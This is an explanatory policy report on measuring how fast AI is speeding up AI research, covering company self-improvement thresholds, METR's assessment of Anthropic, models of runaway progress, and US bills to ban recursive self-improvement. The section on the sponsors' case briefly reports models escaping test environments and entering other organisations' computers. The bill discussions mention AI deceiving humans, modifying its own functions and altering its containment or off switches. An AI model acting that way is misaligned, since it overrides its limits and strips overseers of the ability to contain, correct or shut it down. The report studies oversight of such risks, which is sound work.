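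### The LessWrong critique

The critic also complained that the leading indicator comes too late to be useful, since a model that does research better than the best humans is already the danger. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up suggested to the critic that OpenAI could have chosen a lower number too.

The second problem is that OpenAI does not define what counts as a "generational" improvement or explain how to tell whether two releases represent equal progress. It also doesn't give a test for a superhuman research scientist. A company that wanted to continue development could argue over any of these terms for months.

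Measurement would be difficult even with better definitions. The critic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI of how long pretraining efficiency takes to double, which range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and its efficiency is one of the better-measured trends. The critic concluded that a fivefold acceleration might already be hidden in the uncertainty. But this threefold spread is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the critic preferred, than for OpenAI's fivefold one. An early threshold has to rely on small changes, which are the hardest to measure.

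The third complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. When it released GPT-5.5, outside organisations, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement. A company has the most to lose from a positive finding on self-improvement, because it would have to stop the work that keeps it ahead.

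Finally, the critic called OpenAI's clause on competitors an "escape hatch". It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements in secret, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and "more protective than the other developer" is a low standard if that developer has almost no safeguards. The halt at Critical lasts until safeguards are good enough, so lowering the requirements would also shorten the halt.

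As an alternative, the critic proposed that development should stop when METR's time horizon for a model passes two months, and that an independent body should judge when this has happened. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The critic estimated that the horizon was doubling every three and a half months and would reach two months in about two years.

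This rule is clearer than OpenAI's because an outsider could apply it, but it is also ambiguous. "Two months" could mean about 330 hours of full-time work or more than 1,400 hours on the calendar. At the critic's rate of doubling, the model would pass the second mark about seven months after the first. Someone would also have to time human experts on two-month tasks, which is slow and expensive. The critic conceded that the number was arbitrary and cared more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

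OpenAI does not appear to have replied in public. On the forum, one reader wanted development to stop immediately. The critic agreed in principle but thought a line in the future was more politically acceptable.

OpenAI's design does have an advantage, because requiring a speed-up to last several months filters out false alarms. A single generation of models can arrive quickly by luck, or because a company has just opened a new data centre, and a rule that halts all development should not depend on one fast release. A rule could keep this advantage and still give early warning if it required outside scrutiny at the first signs of a speed-up and a halt only if the speed-up lasted.

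### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. On 2 November, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the current definition of the threshold. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It also said that it did not expect that it could safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge.

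Three days later, METR published its estimate of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

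On 10 November Anthropic amended its registration statement again, setting its share price at $70 to $78 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). In the same filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on expectations about future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

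Anthropic and Cotra therefore agreed that the company had crossed the threshold but gave different reasons. The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, but the difference matters a good deal to people outside the company. An observed doubling would mean that the acceleration had already happened and that METR or another evaluator could check the data, whereas an expected one rests on the company's knowledge of models that nobody else has seen.

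The declaration does show that a company will sometimes report crossing its own threshold, even during a share sale. It probably helped that the disclosure was made to investors, since misleading them can lead to legal penalties that often don't apply to false statements about a voluntary safety policy.

### The training delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

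Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei called this an experiment, and wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The wait directly slows the self-improvement loop by lengthening the interval between finishing one model and using it to build the next. A 14-day wait would slow the loop substantially if a generation took only four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, but it has little effect when generations take several months.

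Anthropic's training delay is not evidence that the threshold can stop anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The policy did not require a delay either. The delay and the declaration may have the same cause, since the company could see its research speeding up.

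Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders cannot verify either measure, because no outsider saw the original training date and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is sufficient and which research counts as safety research. In his essay, Amodei calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies. This could partly address the problem, since the evaluators could check a start date or see what a new model was doing in its first two weeks.

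The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks even if the field as a whole hardly slows.

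### A shared limit

A limit shared by several companies would do more than one company's own limit, but the companies would need a common measure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds each compare the company's rate of progress with its own past rate, so the same rate can be acceptable at one company and alarming at another.

In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested measuring a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which shows how well it predicts text before its later training. A lower loss means a stronger model. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

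Pretraining loss is a single number that researchers already use to forecast how strong a model will be, so using it avoids arguments about what counts as a generation. But Kaplan warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that models learn much of their skill at coding and solving scientific problems after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much better AI researcher.

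## METR's measurement of research acceleration at Anthropic

Companies usually describe AI's contribution to their research by how much work it does, such as lines of code written or days of agent labour. In the autumn of 2026, the outside evaluator METR tried to measure the effect of that work at Anthropic by looking at how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

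### What METR had access to

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for released and unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, and figures on headcount and computing power. METR also saw staff surveys, forecasts for a future model, and documents about research that AI agents had done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees and worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI R&D acceleration.

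METR's access was limited, as both sides agreed in advance to keep particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews, and Anthropic refused a small number of data requests. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

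### How METR measured the pace

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Anthropic uses the same method and adds its internal tests, as abstatisticalconsulting explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

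METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years before that.

METR's result depends partly on models that the public has not seen. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump and a lasting change of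 pace look similar for the first few months, and only later models can show which one occurred.

METR's overall estimate of "around twice" is a judgement that also draws on evidence it could not publish. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its members disagreed. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes a set of tests. METR is less sure how much faster the models are improving at vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

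Several errors could make the estimate too high. AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may be where models improve fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 1.25 times the baseline, an apparent doubling would be only a 1.6-fold increase. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

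### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its computing power more quickly. The company kept adding training chips, but no faster than before. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

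One such cause could be a new research idea that would have worked whether or not AI helped find it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A single invention like this can lead to several quarters of fast progress.

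If the pace of research doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the gain, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI. AI then made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic's own threshold also compares the pace with AI to the pace without it, so METR's headline figure does not by itself show whether the company had crossed that threshold.

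People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, so the speed-up METR measured in October was in research that people still directed. METR also saw some signs that agents working alone will soon matter more.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, and it stated its main conclusions freely.

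Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that METR was investigating. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The first reason is serious, but both are reasons for secrecy, and an outsider cannot tell which one explains the removal of a given page.

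METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the non-public evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even readers who trust METR completely are therefore relying on an expert opinion, plus one index that anyone can examine.

Later assessments may be more open. On 15 October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees may publish without prior approval and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

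### The August risk report

Anthropic had publicly given a lower estimate three months earlier. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the research was moving twice as fast. Anthropic had also become less confident of that judgement, because its models were nearing full marks on its most concrete tests, at which point the tests could no longer measure improvement.

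METR compared this public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

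Part of the gap may come from hindsight, since Anthropic finished training two of the three unreleased models after July. Still, this was METR's second such complaint. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

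### What companies count instead

Companies publish figures about their own research far more often than outside evaluators such as METR can visit. These figures are useful for tracking how the work is changing, but any of them can rise without the models improving any faster.

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. The company put it at more than 80% in May, and it has since passed 90%. The figure covers code that the company accepted and doesn't measure time saved. If a programmer used to write a function in ten minutes and now spends ten minutes describing it to Claude and checking the result, AI's share of that function rises to 100% but the programmer saves no time. The overall share also has less than ten percentage points left to rise, however much research speeds up.

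The amount of code per person has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated how much this might speed up research, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, their output then grows by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. The estimate barely changes if code can partly replace other research work, or if each is of little use without the other.

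Faster researchers do not speed up the whole company by the same factor, because research also needs computers. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the research speed. Eight times as much code therefore implies a research speed-up a little below what METR later measured.

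Kwa thinks the true effect of coding agents could be smaller, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that tracks a long experiment. By the third quarter, the reported increase in code per engineer had reached 45-fold. Under Kwa's method, that would mean research at 2.8 times the old speed, which is close to the top of METR's range and suggests that much of the newest code adds little to research.

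Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. This figure measures how much work people delegate to Claude, which may not make research faster. People can delegate routine work first and keep the difficult parts that set the pace, or delegate work that nobody was waiting for. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if he is right, the extrapolation doesn't show how fast the research will go.

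OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays measures the volume of work, which a company can increase by running more agents. If researchers set five agents on the same problem and keep the best answer, all five agents' work counts toward the ratio, but the researchers have only one result. The ratio would also rise if the human staff worked less. Its rise from 3.1 to 5.7 in three months is large, but it does not mean that the pace of research increased by 80%.

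The highest estimates come from staff opinion. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls on the office chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's rule, a real 12-fold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast, which is more than METR thinks likely.

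People are poor judges of their own speed with AI. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably does help programmers now, but has only weak data on how much. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was worth as much as having every employee fit four hours of work into one, and called a gain of that size very unlikely.

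### When a speed-up feeds itself

Good AI assistants could double the pace of research once, after which it would continue at the new speed. For research to keep accelerating on its own, each improvement in AI must speed it up by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, express this as a condition on software. If AI systems do all the research and the company buys no more chips, it can progress only by making its software more efficient. Doubling that efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, more than doubles software efficiency.

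A laboratory that has done 100 units of research and now does 100 units a year needs 12 months to double its total to 200. If each doubling of total research doubles the software's efficiency twice, the software becomes four times as efficient and the laboratory can then do 400 units a year. The next doubling takes another 200 units, which the laboratory finishes in six months at the new speed, and the doubling after that takes three months.

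Now suppose that a doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of efficiency, making the software 1.41 times as efficient. The laboratory speeds up to 141 units a year and needs 17 months for the next 200 units. It then needs two years for the next 400. The software keeps improving, but each gain of the same size takes longer than the last.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Time if each doubling makes software 4 times as efficient | Time if each doubling makes software 1.41 times as efficient |
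|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 34 months |

If each doubling of effort yields exactly one doubling of efficiency, every row takes 12 months and progress is steady.

The times in the middle column never add up to more than two years, however many rows the table has. Taken literally, this means unlimited progress by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, shows why that outcome is harder to reach than such models suggest. An improvement speeds up research only after someone has built it into a working system. The paper calls the time this takes the generation time, and it would have to shrink rapidly towards zero for progress to become unlimited by a fixed date. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, the fourth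 row could not happen as written. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would still be alarming.

METR's measurement does not establish which column Anthropic is in, because the condition assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At Anthropic, people still direct the work and computing power is growing. The result does count against the most pessimistic estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, since METR had expected diminishing returns to make any substantial acceleration unlikely. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising from one generation of models to the next by more than the extra chips can explain.

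### The objection from experiments and computing power

Many researchers doubt that runaway software progress is possible on a fixed stock of chips, because AI research depends on experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it. If agents propose ten times as many methods but the chips can test no more than before, most of the proposals will have to wait.

Greenblatt's rule gives a moderate version of this objection. Ten times the labour on the same chips makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times makes it about 13 times as fast. In the accelerating example above, software four times as efficient would then make research only 2.1 times as fast. The second doubling of effort would take about 11 months instead of six, and the third a little over ten. The process still accelerates, but slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

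The bottleneck also makes acceleration harder to achieve. On Greenblatt's figures, each doubling of effort must yield about 1.8 doublings of efficiency instead of one. A laboratory that got 1.5 would speed up if only labour mattered, but slow down if experiments mattered this much. The exponent of 0.55 is one researcher's rough estimate, so the prediction depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

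Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. The strictest version of the objection, that every advance needs a fixed amount of computing and extra researchers add nothing once the chips are busy, therefore goes too far. But small experiments can replace large ones only when their results carry over to full-scale models, and in Anthropic's agent-run study of supervision they did not carry over cleanly.

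Outside the thought experiment, companies buy more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same rule multiplies research speed by about 1.6 a year before counting any contribution from AI. A shortage of experiments might therefore slow a laboratory with a fixed number of chips but have little effect on one that keeps building data centres.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training or experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. A limit could also lie in one of the topics that the interviews left out. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check very little of the finding that matters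 most for whether the pace will keep rising.

### What a regulator could use

A measurement like METR's is good enough to justify an inspection but too imprecise to enforce a ban that takes effect when research speed doubles. The plausible range runs from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold speed-up, so a company accused of crossing a twofold legal limit could cite the same report in its defence. The whole range is well below 5, so the method could show with some confidence that a company had not reached a fivefold speed-up.

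A rule would have to define the speed-up precisely. Anthropic's research is about twice as fast as it was in the past, but nearer 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, on METR's central estimates. The rule would also have to specify whether it applies to a model or to a company. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed that Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for accelerated research a day before declaring that the company itself had. Both statements can be true, and if the law didn't specify which one counts, a company could choose whichever suited it.

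The regulator would need the full report and the scores for unreleased models, since the public models gave a lower figure. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap concerns rival developers and does not apply to an official who can keep the material confidential. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it. A standing requirement for companies to hand it over would be more orderly and would let the regulator compare them on the same index.

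A regulator would also have to work faster than METR, whose assessment took 11 weeks. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take about five months. The regulator could save time by setting the baseline and tests in advance, collecting scores whenever a company finishes training a model, and having new tests ready before the old ones stop registering improvement. If it also recorded how long each generation of models took to develop and how much computing power went into experiments, it could begin to distinguish a one-time gain in speed from one that leads to further gains.

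## American bills to ban self-improving AI and their definitions

Members of the US Congress proposed several bans on self-improving AI in 2026, but none of the wordings they have made public defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) clearly enough for a criminal law. Under such a law, an engineer must be able to work out in advance whether her job could send her to prison. OpenAI and Anthropic can use vaguer thresholds because each company interprets its own.

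### What existing definitions describe

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications since 1965 have used for RSI and its expected effects. Most never spread beyond the publication that coined them. The terms also describe different kinds of things, so a court would need different evidence for each.

Some definitions concern a system's design. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI" designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. A court could read design documents and emails to find out what the engineers intended. But AI companies mostly use a model designed for general work to help build a separate, later model. A company could therefore reach full RSI with a model that nobody had designed for that purpose.

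In the same year, Steve Omohundro thought that any rational system would try to improve itself, and that his account of self-improving AI therefore applied to all AI. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than is usually assumed. Their disagreement matters little for a ban, because a company can order a model to build its successor even if the model would not do so on its own.

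Other definitions are based on what a system can do. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic define RSI as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A court could apply this definition if testers had given the system that job under agreed conditions. The word "fully" would help the defence, since a system that still needed a person for one step would fall outside the definition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a slightly different capability, the ability to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The defence would then look for one such worker's job that the system could not do.

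A rate of progress is harder to prove. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe better software alone producing several years of AI progress in one year. To apply that description, a court would need a baseline, a unit of progress and a way to separate the effects of better software from those of extra chips. METR's rough estimate of a doubling at Anthropic might meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

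Economic outcomes are the easiest to check, because a judge could look up the figures. The economist William Nordhaus, for example, would say that a "singularity" had arrived when economic growth passed 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years. But statisticians publish growth figures after the growth has happened, and no prosecutor could show which company had caused it.

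Ajeya Cotra proposed a comparison that fits none of these groups. She says AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing all the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. This reflects an important aspect of dependence on AI, but a company could test it only by having all its researchers stop work.

A definition by capability is the most useful of these for preventing harm, if the law specifies the test. Criminal courts are more used to judging acts, such as whether a particular manager started a training run on a certain day without permission, but hardly any of the definitions in Cunningham's catalogue describe an act.

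### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both versions are in committee.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Three weeks earlier, before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar released a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a wider definition that included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks".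 A good chatbot that drafts contracts, writes programs and solves mathematics problems might already have met that definition.

The bill bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill lists six of these traits, and that any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

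Other traits concern weapons, hacking and control. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The capacity to modify its own functions could also cover self-improvement, and perhaps much smaller changes. For example, many AI agents keep a file of instructions for themselves and edit it as they work, which changes how they behave afterwards.

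Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even inside a company. Covering internal use is a strength, because self-improvement would happen in the laboratory, possibly long before the public saw the model, and a ban that applied only on release would come too late. The ban on possession is more troubling, because anyone who kept a copy of a downloadable coding model might be breaking the law if the model could speed up AI research.

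### The pause and the penalties

A separate part of the bill would pause the development of advanced AI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the pause in the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (basic calculations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

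The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. An administration that disliked the pause would have a reason to set up the department quickly. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

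A limit on training operations is easier to apply than a limit on what a system can do, because companies plan and pay for their computing power. But it becomes less useful as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about a third as many next year and a ninth as many the year after. The head of the department would adjust the limit annually, but if AI discovers better training methods, even annual changes could be too slow.

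The law firm Linklaters raised this problem in *Are we approaching the foothills of GenAI recursive self-improvement*, after a paper described a model that had found algorithms for improving AI. The firm noted that improvements in algorithms are probably harder to evaluate, and so to regulate, than the amount of computing power. For this reason, the EU's AI Act allows changes to its own computing threshold.

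Company decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that employees who are not decision-makers could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. They could also forfeit assets and intellectual property.

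### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar want a law in place before anyone builds superintelligence. They point to recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' computers. They also complain that AI companies keep racing ahead despite promising to pause if their technology outpaces their safeguards. Casar told reporters that no other industry limits itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

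The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Casar also cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. In the WYSO interview *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he said it found that about 70% of Americans favour an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% oppose one. The poll gives little support to the precursor clause, because someone can oppose superintelligence without wanting to ban a programming assistant that speeds up AI research.

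The most common objection to a pause is that China would continue development. Casar replied that American limits would show the United States was serious about an international agreement. He added that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so American rules and export controls would slow them down too. The second argument is plausible for companies that mostly follow American work, but it would weaken as they learned to make progress independently. The bill would impose the American pause immediately but only directs the government to pursue international agreements.

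### Whether the bill already covers today's models

Schlangen mainly objects that the precursor clause would outlaw systems that companies already use. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who warned in their announcement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another banned trait.

A defence lawyer could argue that "automate" refers to the whole process of AI research, which people still direct. American courts sometimes resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so this narrow reading might succeed. In their announcement, the sponsors similarly object to AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets RSI, which the outlet explains as models building better versions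 of themselves without human input.

However, "automate" can also cover part of a process, as when a dishwasher automates washing-up even though someone has to load it. The narrow reading also doesn't limit "greatly accelerate", which applies however closely people direct the work. METR's central estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly".

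Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial risk without good reason. An executive who had read METR's report would struggle to claim she didn't know her company's models might have the banned trait. Her lawyers would probably tell her to stop the work rather than wait for a court to settle what "greatly" means, so the wide reading could affect what companies do even if judges later rejected it.

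His objection is convincing as a criticism of the wording, but it does not show that Congress should leave AI research alone. The sponsors could answer most of it by defining how much automation or acceleration they mean. If they do want to stop today's research agents, they could say so and defend that goal.

### Narrower proposals

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a more targeted plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, on 28 September. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban recursively self-improving models and models that change their own main goals, containment or off switches without human involvement. Companies could do such work only after federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December.

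The agency would license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside every leading AI company. Employees who disabled safeguards or shutdown switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. These offences are easier to prove than that a system has reached a banned level of capability, because disabling a switch is an act that someone commits at a particular time.

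Khanna said on television that RSI is AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", and that nobody could build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He also supports the Sanders-Casar bill, whose sponsors say that models can already automate research. The two claims are compatible because Khanna means full RSI, while the sponsors' statement could also describe a compounding speed-up. But Congress would have to choose one meaning before writing a law.

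Casar has since suggested a short bill of his own. He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate. He also told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill.

That bill does not define RSI, so a short version would still need a definition. If Casar copied the precursor clause, the short bill would keep the most disputed part and drop only the new department, the general pause and the other traits. If he used Khanna's explanation instead, companies could probably continue everything they do today. A short bill would give opponents fewer parts to attack, but its effect would depend almost entirely on the definition.

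In June, Representative Brad Sherman of California took another approach in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which proposed extending a defined term in a bill of more than 1,000 pages to include any AI process that "may possess" certain traits. One group of traits, "indicator properties of ambition", includes misalignment, hacking and "recursively self-improving AI". Sherman did not define the last phrase either.

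A second problem is that the wording treats self-improvement as a sign of ambition. A program that searches for better training settings can improve a model without anything resembling ambition, and a model with harmful goals might never improve itself. Because almost any AI process "may" have one of these properties, a court would find little in the wording to help it decide what to exclude.

### How the wordings apply to six activities

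Six activities show how far the proposals differ. The first four are routine or close to it:

- A program trains many small models with different settings, such as how strongly each mistake changes the model, and keeps the settings that work best.
- An AI system writes code for training a new model, and engineers review it before using it.
- A model writes solutions to mathematics problems, software removes the wrong answers, and engineers train the next model on the rest.
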